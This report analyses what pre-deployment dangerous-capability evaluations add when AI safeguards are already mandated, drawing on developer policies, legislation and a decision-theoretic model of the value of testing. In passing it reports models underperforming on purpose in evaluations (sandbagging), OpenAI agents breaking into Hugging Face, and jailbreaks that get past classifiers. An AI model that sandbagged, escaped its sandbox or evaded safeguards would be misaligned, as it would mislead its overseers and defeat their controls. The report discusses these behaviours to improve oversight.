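# What pre-deployment dangerous-capability evaluations add when safeguards are already required

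## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what does it mean that safeguards are already required?

A dangerous-capability evaluation, or capability evaluation for short, tests whether an AI model can do something that would substantially help cause severe harm. Developers run it before releasing the model. They might test whether the model could guide someone with an undergraduate science degree to a working biological weapon, or break into a defended computer network without human help. In September 2023, AI companies began publishing policies that connect such tests to protective measures. Twelve of these policies existed by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that also tests models.

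In the simplest form of such a policy, a developer tests the model and adds protection if the result is bad. Increasingly, developers add protection first. They may do so because training used a very large amount of computing power, because the previous model already had protection, or because nobody can rule out the danger. They still run the test, which takes time and money, but what it adds is much less obvious.

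### What developers test, and how

Three threats appear in most of the policies METR compared: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Automating AI research harms nobody directly, but it could lead to the other dangerous abilities very quickly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives this reasoning in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

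*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a skill in one of these fields a dangerous capability only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Which constraints matter depends on the actor. A model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges, so its explanation helps a novice little, though it may help a state with an industrial base a good deal.

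Question sets are the cheapest way to test. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of multiple-choice virology questions with images, and a developer can compare a model's score with the average score of human experts. In agent tasks, the model gets tools and a multi-step job, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or doing research engineering that human experts have also attempted. In expert red-teaming, a specialist tries to get as much help as possible from the model with a catastrophic scenario, then rates that help. Experts' ratings can differ widely. In the tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 on a par with a knowledgeable specialist,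 while a third gave it a 0.

Trials with novices come closest to measuring the harm itself. Researchers give one group access to a model, leave a control group with ordinary resources, and compare how many people in each group complete a task. The results depend heavily on the task. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. A developer who saw only the second study might be reassured too early, because a null result can reflect a small sample or a quirk of the design, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

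The Forum, an association of large AI developers, sorts evaluations by the kind of argument they support:

- A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one whose risk the developer has already accepted. If the new model scores consistently lower, the matter can rest there. This takes days.
- A bottleneck assessment starts from experts' views on which step defeats most would-be attackers, for example hands-on laboratory skill, and checks whether the model gets people past it. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings are worrying.
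- A threat simulation has people, or the model alone, work through a safe stand-in for a large part of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum considers these the most direct measure of risk, and so expensive that they may not be feasible for every model.

Developers tend to start with an easy comparison between models and test further only if that doesn't settle the question. For the AI-research threshold, Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 on the grounds that it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation.

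### From a score to a threshold

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a rule calls for stronger safeguards. This debate often uses labels from Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. One of these labels names a set of safeguards, and the rest name levels of ability.

- ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a tier of safeguards. The term comes from the system of tiers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), and the company still speaks of "ASL-3 protections".
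- CB-1 is Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain them and use them, with potential for catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 is Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons: with the model, a well-funded team could do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred such people.
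- High is the level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys such a model.
- Critical is OpenAI's level for a qualitatively new threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI then requires safeguards even during development.

These thresholds describe what people could do with a model's help, which no test measures directly, so developers rely on cut-off scores and considerable judgement. Anthropic used three automated tests for CB-1 on Mythos 5.1. The first had two long virology tasks with a cut-off of 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the second, the Virology Capabilities Test, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. The third test measured the ability to get dangerous DNA orders past gene-synthesis companies' screening. To reach even the lower level of concern,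 the model had to meet every criterion for all ten pathogens, but it did so for only one. Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. It also plans to retire the DNA test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically.

Judgement matters even more at higher thresholds. On CB-2, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's finding depends on human-intensive evaluations. For AI research, Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation. Much of the evidence for that has to come from the pace of the company's own work.

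A model's test score can be wrong about whether the model is above the capability threshold. This report therefore calls a model dangerous if its actual capabilities are above the threshold and harmless if they are below it, whatever the tests indicate. A harmless model in this sense can still do some harm, such as writing spam.

### Safeguards, and the model without them

Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a capable model can do. The ASL-3 protections, a typical set, include classifiers (automated filters that check the model's exchanges in real time and block the worrying ones), exemptions for vetted users, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks, which are ways to get around the restrictions. They also include security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

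A capability evaluation measures what a model can do without its safeguards. If testers put dangerous questions to a model with its restrictions in place, a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or only that it refused. The Frontier Model Forum describes "low-refusal" versions that developers keep for testing, reasoning that even attackers with few resources can often get past refusals. Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 for its red-teaming and several of its CB-1 scores, though that version still occasionally refused.

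In a safeguard test, by contrast, testers leave the protections on and try to defeat them. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Fable to the general public with strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos to vetted users with looser ones. A finding about what the weights can do applies to both products, but jailbreakers' failure to defeat Fable's classifiers does not show how safe Mythos is.

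### Three arrangements

The trigger of a safeguard requirement is the fact that brings the requirement into force. Developers and regulators can choose among several triggers, and their choice determines how much the requirement depends on the capability evaluation.

A test result can be what triggers the requirement for safeguards. Under Amazon's policy, as METR quotes it, the development team applies safeguards when evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed a critical threshold. The test is therefore the only way under the policy to identify which models need safeguards.

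The trigger for safeguards can also be something easier to establish than a dangerous capability, with testing done in addition. One candidate is training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, which developers can forecast early. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models for stricter duties. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk". They would use it only as an initial filter for closer scrutiny and precautionary measures, with capability thresholds as the key trigger for further safeguards. A compute threshold may trigger safeguards or only testing, and protection is in place before the test result only if the threshold triggers safeguards.

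A developer can also justify safeguards with little new testing when a model's predecessor already had them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 CB-1 protections on the argument that it is generally more capable than earlier models, which the company had already conservatively treated as having CB-1 capabilities. That argument relies partly on how the earlier models were treated and partly on precaution, and it barely depends on a new biology score. The role of testing is less clear in other cases, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic deployed it with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5 and wrote that it did so on the basis of its assessments, but an outsider cannot tell whether a reassuring test result would have led to different protections.

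Finally, a developer can safeguard every frontier model. The Frontier Model Forum mentions that developers may deploy "preemptive safeguards", designed to suffice across the whole range of possible test results, and continue detailed testing during a limited release. A developer that does this for every model doesn't have to wait for test results, but whether its safeguards are sufficient depends on whether it has guessed the range correctly.

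A flagged model is one that must have safeguards before its evaluation results are known. Some models are flagged because they meet a trigger that is easier to check than an evaluation. If a developer safeguards every frontier model, all of its frontier models are flagged. It is an open question what an evaluation adds for flagged models.

### What a correct test can fail to change

The baseline rule is what a developer would do with each model if it ran no evaluation. An evaluation's marginal contribution is the difference in outcome between using that rule alone and using it with the evaluation added.

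Suppose a developer's baseline rule is to give every successor to a safeguarded model the same classifiers. Testers correctly find that a new successor could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the developer releases it with the classifiers it would have had anyway. The test's marginal contribution for this model is zero. If the developer's baseline rule were instead to release without classifiers, the same test would be just as accurate, but its contribution would be the difference between releasing a dangerous model with protection and releasing it without.

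A test changes what happens to a flagged model only if the developer reclassifies it, which means treating it differently because of the result. The developer adds safeguards when it reclassifies a model upward and removes some when it reclassifies one downward. If testers wrongly clear a dangerous model and the developer then removes its safeguards, the world is worse off than if nobody had tested the model.

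A flag also applies only to particular safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was flagged for the CB-1 protections. Anthropic separately judged that it fell short of CB-2, which has a wider set of protections, but applied expanded biology safeguards anyway. Developers sometimes consider how much an evaluation would add. Anthropic may skip expensive work, such as trials with novices, for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment. It may also spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the relevant safeguards are in place.

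### Two kinds of false positive

The obvious drawback of safeguarding models without waiting for a test is needless protection, which people call a "false positive" in two different senses. A model-level false positive is a harmless model that a developer treats as dangerous. A request-level false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, such as a student's question about how vaccines work, and it can occur whether or not the model is dangerous.

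A capability evaluation can correct a model-level false positive by showing that the model never needed the safeguards. It doesn't help the student using a model that does need them, because she needs a better classifier. Anthropic expects the classifiers on Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some benign or borderline uses, because it chose a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cyber skills. The company reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but it counts only uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". That count leaves out harmless requests that fall inside the deliberate margin, even though blocking them hurts users just as much.

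The two kinds are also connected. When a harmless model is given strict classifiers, much of the damage consists of the harmless requests they block, along with the expense and delay of the safeguards. Counting the damage from the misjudged model and from its blocked requests separately would therefore count the same loss twice.

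## Which rules require safeguards whatever the evaluation finds?

Very few laws require safeguards whatever the evaluation finds. Several now single out powerful models by their training compute, before anyone has tested them, but they mostly require the developer to assess the risks, publish a plan for managing them and follow that plan. None of the statutes below lists the classifiers or access limits that a model must have. When a model gets specific safeguards before its test results come in, it is usually because of the developer's own policy.

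| Rule | What triggers it | Does it fix particular safeguards? | Does it also require evaluation? | Can a reassuring result lift safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (in force) | Training compute above 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Only "adequate" cybersecurity; the developer chooses the rest | Yes | Mostly |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Training compute above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | No; the developer must follow its own published framework | Yes, by methods the developer chooses | If the developer's framework allows it |
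| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) and Illinois's SB 315 | Both follow California's design | No | As in California | As in California |
| Voluntary US tests | A White House request, 30 days before release | None made public | The test is the whole request | There is nothing to lift |
| US hazard-level proposal | The model's hazard level | Yes, a set for each level | In effect, yes | Yes, by placing the model lower |
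| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 3 | A judgement that the model has crossed, or may have crossed, a capability threshold | Partly | Yes, with exceptions | In principle |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and stage reviews | High or Critical capability; for some controls, simply being a frontier model | Partly | Yes | Only those that depend on capability |

### Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, so the duties can arise while the model is still in training.

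Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. Cybersecurity comes closest to a safeguard required whatever the evaluation finds. The duty to mitigate depends on the assessment. If a competent evaluation shows that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, the developer has little biological risk to mitigate, however much compute it used to train the model.

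The developer can also contest the classification by arguing that its model, though above the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can reject this argument, but if it accepts, all four duties no longer apply. Evaluation results are the obvious evidence to offer, so a reassuring test could in principle help persuade the Commission to lift them.

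A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail than Article 55, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the article. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, then choose safeguards that bring the model's risk within that limit. The Code lists examples, such as filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and widening access in stages, but does not require any one of them for every model.

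The Code also relaxes some testing requirements for models "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risk the developer has already found acceptable. For a given risk, the new model must score no higher than the older one on light benchmarks, and no known difference in its design, abilities or safeguards may give reason to expect more risk. The developer can then do without the independent outside evaluators the Code otherwise requires for that risk. This exemption does not permit the developer to remove safeguards, and a developer could hardly claim it after removing the filters that made the older model acceptable.

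Elsewhere, the Code does let a finding of low capability remove a specific safeguard. Its security measures do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief could download the more capable model instead.

### California and the states that followed

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the public summary of its safety framework under the European Code.

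SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they apply mitigations based on those assessments, and how they protect unreleased weights. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new model. California leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls this an answer to an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating too early may entrench the wrong measures and regulating too late leaves people exposed.

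The statute lets a developer either wait for test results or safeguard every model, but it makes that choice binding. If a company's framework promises the same classifiers for every successor to a safeguarded model, the company must provide them whatever the successor scores, until it amends the framework. It must publish any material amendment, with a justification, within 30 days. In California, then, the law can require safeguards whatever the evaluation finds, but only if the developer has committed to them in its own framework.

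In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An assessment that found such a risk could therefore have stopped a release. The governor's amendments replaced this ban with text close to California's SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also count Illinois among the states whose frameworks SB 53 inspired.

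California may now go further. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released a panel's recommendation that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughant training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The standards could name particular safeguards, which would then apply before any test, or they could be rules about how to test. The most concrete safeguard listed in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) is an emergency shutdown mechanism, which developers of large systems would have to demonstrate. The panel also suggested that officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose who examines them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate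 hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

### Federal tests and proposals

The federal government asks for voluntary tests and, so far as the public knows, attaches no safeguards to them. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early August the White House had completed a framework for measuring how well frontier models can hack, following an executive order of 2 June 2026. The White House asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to Semafor, whose columnist thinks the real use of the arrangement is to give the government a head start on what is coming. The details remain unpublished, so outsiders can't tell what a bad result would lead to. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the details, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks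 fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

The September accord between President Trump and the heads of the large AI companies is voluntary too, and centres on internal and external auditors who would assess safety, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

Most of the bills before Congress use a cheap trigger for scrutiny and demand stronger evidence before anyone restricts a model:

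- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would make federal testing compulsory for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could not deploy without taking part, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes. Compute here triggers the test and leaves the safeguards open.
- The FRONTIER Act would base audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
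- Anthropic's own draft bill would have large developers test their models and publish safety plans. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge of a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

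The ordinary duties in the Anthropic draft bill don't depend on the evaluation's result, so a reassuring result would free the developer from very little, although a worrying one would be important evidence in court. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since outlined legislation that would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further and would let the government block models that independent testing finds unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 would also set federal safeguards, and auditors would verify that developers meet them before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

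*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal reported in November 2026, goes furthest towards fixed safeguards. It names no author or issuing body, so its political backing is unclear. It criticises the practice of letting companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Instead, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and would publish the levels within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then test whether each model's safeguards match its risk.

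This scheme is based on the hazard categories of nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of laboratories. A laboratory's containment level depends on what scientists know about the pathogen. With a new AI model, somebody has to find out what it can do before assigning it a level, unless the agencies assign levels by compute or some other shortcut. Fixed safeguards for each level would therefore make capability evaluations more important. A test result that moved a model from one level to the next would change a whole list of protections, whether or not the result was correct.

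### What companies require of themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* formally ties its safeguard requirements to the High and Critical capability levels, so they do not apply to a model that falls short of High. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation.

In practice, OpenAI has been more cautious than that. In August 2026 it tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). "Cannot rule out" is a much easier condition to meet than "has reached", and it means that controls apply unless an evaluation shows the model is harmless.

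OpenAI may also relax its requirements, regardless of its own model's score, if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards and overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. It is uncertain how much of this will remain, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

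OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the clearest safeguards that no test result can lift. OpenAI now believes it should train frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. These controls apply because the model is a frontier model. OpenAI adopted them after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It concluded from the incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which means confining a model to a sealed computing environment.

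A capability result can still raise or lower the safeguards required above this floor. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and determines whether the protections together are enough for the model's capabilities and the access it will have.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works by thresholds too. Since version 3, which took effect in February 2026, it has separated the protections Anthropic plans to maintain whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Under the policy, a model that clearly fell short of CB-1 would not need the CB-1 protections. But for a successor such as Mythos 5.1, a reassuring biology score would have to outweigh the argument from its predecessors, and Anthropic may reasonably doubt that any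 single score could.

### Changing the threshold instead of the model

A developer can also change which models need safeguards by rewriting the threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2 in 2026. Under the earlier wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team with novel chemical or biological weapons. Under the later wording, it has to "functionally substitute" for a world-leading specialist.

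A well-funded team of competent virologists might lack one rare kind of expertise. A model could read the literature for them, find mistakes in their protocols and save them months of work, but still be unable to supply the missing expert's judgement. The same model, with the same weights and answers, would be above the old threshold because it helps the team significantly, but below the new one because it doesn't replace anyone.

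If the rest of the definition stays the same, the new wording can only move models from above the threshold to below it. Any model that can stand in for the specialist also helps significantly, but many models might help significantly without being able to stand in for the specialist. Because a model counts as dangerous only if it is above the threshold, the rewording alone can mean that a dangerous model no longer counts as one. A test result that correctly put that model above the old threshold would be a false positive under the new one. Someone comparing Anthropic's findings before and after the change might credit the evaluations with a reclassification that the rewording caused.

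There are decent reasons for the new wording. It is unclear how much help counts as "significant", and as models improve, nearly all of them will help an expert team somewhat. If every new model crosses the threshold, it no longer separates the worrying ones from the rest. Substitution is easier to test, at least in principle, because testers can give the same problem to the model and to a specialist and compare the answers.

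A model that made many teams moderately faster could add as much risk as one that replaced a single expert for one team, but only the older wording would clearly cover the first model. A developer that writes its own threshold also has an interest in where it falls, especially when its models are close to it. Reporting each result under both wordings would take little extra work and would let outsiders see whether the model or the definition had changed.

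### Why use compute at all?

If capability is hard to define and measure, a simpler trigger for safeguards is attractive. The underlying concern is risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes thresholds that quantify this risk from capability thresholds. Capability is a less direct measure of risk, and compute is less direct still. Less direct measures are easier to check but less accurate as triggers.

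The best argument for basing safeguards on training compute is that a developer budgets compute before training starts, and so can have classifiers and security for the weights ready when the model is finished. A capability evaluation requires a model to test, so by the time testers find that the model can design a weapon, the weights already exist and somebody could steal them.

Compute is also harder to game than an evaluation result. Large training runs leave contracts, electricity bills and server logs. An evaluation result depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability, and a developer that would prefer a low score has little reason to try harder. The model might also underperform on purpose, which can lower its score without changing the number of operations used to train it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists this behaviour, called sandbagging,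 among its areas for further research.

But the relation between compute and ability keeps changing. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a dangerous ability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations would need about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. A model with that ability would fall below the American threshold in the first year and the European one in the third, but it would be just as dangerous. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, for example by giving it better tools or more time to reason, while adding little to the total compute.

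The compute threshold also covers harmless models. As hardware gets cheaper, more developers can afford 10^25 operations, and some will use them to train models that are not very capable or that never saw the relevant biology. Raising the threshold would exempt more of these models, but also more dangerous ones that were trained efficiently. Lowering it would cover more of both. No threshold avoids both errors, and a fixed one gets worse with time, so it matters who can change it. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's threshold by delegated act as algorithms and hardware improve. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

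California adds a revenue test, which spares small firms the paperwork, but a developer's revenue doesn't indicate how dangerous its model is. A well-funded lab with no product could build a powerful model and earn nothing. Anthropic's proposed federal framework addresses this case by also covering developers of very large models if they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

These errors support using compute as an initial filter, the role Koessler and colleagues gave it. If a harmless model falls above the compute threshold, an evaluation can correct the error, provided the rule takes the result into account. A dangerous model below the threshold is harder to catch. If the same threshold determines both who must add safeguards and who must test, nobody has to run the evaluation that would reveal the mistake.

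## When can a test result change what is done?

An evaluation can improve a decision only if at least one possible result would change it. Decision theorists measure the improvement as the value of information, which is the expected outcome of choosing the best action after seeing the result minus the expected outcome of choosing the best action without it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use this definition to calculate how much an explanation of an AI's prediction could help a doctor. The definition also applies to capability evaluations.

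If a developer would safeguard a model whatever the test result, it can expect the same outcome as if it had safeguarded the model without testing. The test therefore adds no value, even before subtracting its cost.

Doctors often have tests available whose results wouldn't change treatment. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter in a book on assessing medical technology, describes men with typical chest pain on exertion, about 90% of whom have coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that probability to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would start medication at a probability well below 76%, so neither result would change that decision for them. Similarly, testing a new AI model may not change what is done if its predecessor was probably dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that accurate evaluation results can also have no effect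 because other priorities override them.

An ideal decision-maker never does worse by looking at free information, since it can always ignore the result. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, found a version of this argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, which predates I. J. Good's better-known 1967 proof.

However, real decision-makers can make worse decisions after seeing a recommendation than if they had never seen it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this can happen when people treat a recommendation as new evidence although it rests partly on facts they already had, and so count those facts twice. Developers could make the same mistake with test results. Suppose a developer suspects that a new model is dangerous because its predecessor scored well on a virology benchmark. A high score for the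 new model on the same benchmark partly repeats the old evidence, because any flaw in the benchmark affects both scores.

### Safeguarding without a test

To find out when a test is worth running, one first has to know what the developer should do without it. That depends on three quantities:

- p is the probability that the model is dangerous.
- B is the net gain from safeguarding a dangerous model.
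- C is the cost of safeguarding a harmless model.

Safeguarding gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so its expected gain is pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive when p is greater than C/(B + C).

*Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) considers a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. Anticoagulant drugs reduce the risk of death from 10% to 2% if there is a clot, but carry a 1% risk of fatal bleeding if there isn't. The benefit of treating a patient with a clot (B) is therefore 8 percentage points, the harm of treating one without (C) is 1, and the doctor should treat if the probability of a clot is above 1/9, or about 11%. Doctors should often treat patients who probably don't have the disease, because failing to treat a sick patient is much worse than treating a healthy one.

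The same is probably true of safeguards. If, for example, B is 95 and C is 5, in whatever units the developer uses for harm, the developer should safeguard any model that has more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. At that threshold, 19 out of 20 models would be harmless.

### When testing is worth its price

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of testing first. They showed that a doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below a "testing threshold", should treat without testing if it is above a higher "test-treatment threshold", and should test if it is between the two.

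Both thresholds depend on the test's accuracy and on T, the total loss from running it, including any expense, delay or harm. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and specificity is the share of harmless models that it clears. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives the value of a test for each starting point.

If the developer would otherwise leave the model without safeguards, the test helps by catching dangerous models and hurts by raising false alarms. It is worth running when

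p × sensitivity × B − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × C > T.

If the developer would otherwise safeguard the model, the test helps by clearing harmless models and hurts by clearing dangerous ones. It is worth running when

(1 − p) × specificity × C − p × (1 − sensitivity) × B > T.

Suppose the test in the invented case costs 0.5 and has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The first condition becomes 76p − 0.5(1 − p) > 0.5, which holds when p is above about 1.3%. The second becomes 4.5(1 − p) − 19p > 0.5, which holds when p is below about 17%. The developer should therefore do nothing when p is below 1.3%, test when it is between 1.3% and 17%, and safeguard without testing when it is above 17%.

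| Chance the model is dangerous | Chance after a reassuring result | Chance after a worrying result | Net value of the test if the developer is free to choose | Net value if safeguards are mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 7.5% | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 5% | 1.2% | 30% | +2.8 | −0.5 |
| 10% | 2.4% | 47% | +1.7 | −0.5 |
| 15% | 3.8% | 59% | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 30% | 8.7% | 77% | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The test is most valuable when the developer initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 5%, because it is then indifferent between safeguarding and not safeguarding, and any evidence helps. If the initial chance is 30%, even a reassuring result lowers it only to 8.7%, which is still above 5%. The developer should therefore keep the safeguards whatever the result, and the test costs 0.5 without changing the decision. A developer that removed the safeguards anyway would do worse, with an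 expected loss of about 3.

For a model that the developer would otherwise safeguard, the test's sensitivity matters most, because removing safeguards from a dangerous model is the worse mistake. If the sensitivity were 0.95 instead of 0.8, testing would be worthwhile up to a 43% probability that the model is dangerous, but if it were 0.6, that limit would fall to about 9%.

A developer can raise sensitivity by running two tests and removing safeguards only if both are reassuring. If each has the accuracy above and their errors are independent, the pair catches 96% of dangerous models and clears 81% of harmless ones. Running the second test only when the first is reassuring saves some money. With that saving, the pair is worth its cost up to a probability of about 41%.

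Independence is a strong assumption, though. Böttcher and Felder also make it, but note that the results of medical tests may be correlated in practice. Two capability evaluations could easily fail together, for example if the same team didn't try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, or if the model underperformed on purpose in both. If the second test misses every dangerous model the first one missed, it adds no protection against wrongly removing a safeguard.

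### When the safeguards are mandatory

Now suppose a rule requires the developer to use the safeguards whatever the evaluation finds. No result can change the decision about those safeguards, so for that decision the test is worth exactly −T. In the invented case, that is −0.5 at every probability (last column of the table).

The mandate's effect depends on the model. At a probability of 30%, it changes nothing, because a sensible developer would have kept the safeguards anyway. At 10%, it turns a test with a net value of about 1.7 into a pure expense. If a regulator makes safeguards permanent for such models and also requires developers to test whether the models need them, nobody can use the results to decide whether to keep the safeguards.

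A crude trigger, such as training compute, can make the case for allowing removal look stronger than it is by flagging a model that is probably harmless. Suppose the probability of danger is only 2%. A test that could lift the safeguards would be worth about 3.5 more than keeping them mandatory. But safeguards do more harm than good at that probability, so the regulator could gain 3.0 of this by not flagging the model, and the test's information adds only the remaining 0.5.

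An evaluation's marginal contribution compares it with the baseline rule, whatever that rule is, while the value of information compares it with the best decision anyone could make without the test. An evaluation can therefore have a large marginal contribution because the baseline rule was poor. In Europe, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute, so much of a good evaluation's value might come from correcting cases that the compute threshold misclassifies.

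### Adding a stronger option

The −T result holds only if the developer has nothing else to decide. In practice, the developer can add stronger safeguards, limit who gets access, or hold the model back. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) names the diversity of possible release strategies as one reason deployment decisions are hard, but this diversity also makes testing a flagged model more useful, because the result can affect which strategy the developer chooses.

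Suppose the developer must keep the required safeguards but can add a stronger set. Adding it brings a net benefit of 20 if the model is dangerous and a net loss of 5 if the model is harmless. Without a test, the developer should add the stronger set when the probability of danger is above 5/(20 + 5), or 20%.

For a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, the developer would therefore use only the required safeguards. A worrying result raises the chance to 47%, and the developer then adds the stronger set. The value of the test is now 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 for the dangerous models it catches, minus 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 for the false alarms, minus the test's cost of 0.5. The total is +0.65, although the required safeguards haven't changed.

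If the probability of danger is 30%, the developer would add the stronger set without testing, but would not add it after a reassuring result. The test is then worth +1.45. The same test of the same model was worthless for deciding whether to remove the basic safeguards. In this example, testing is worthwhile when the probability of danger is between about 6% and 47%.

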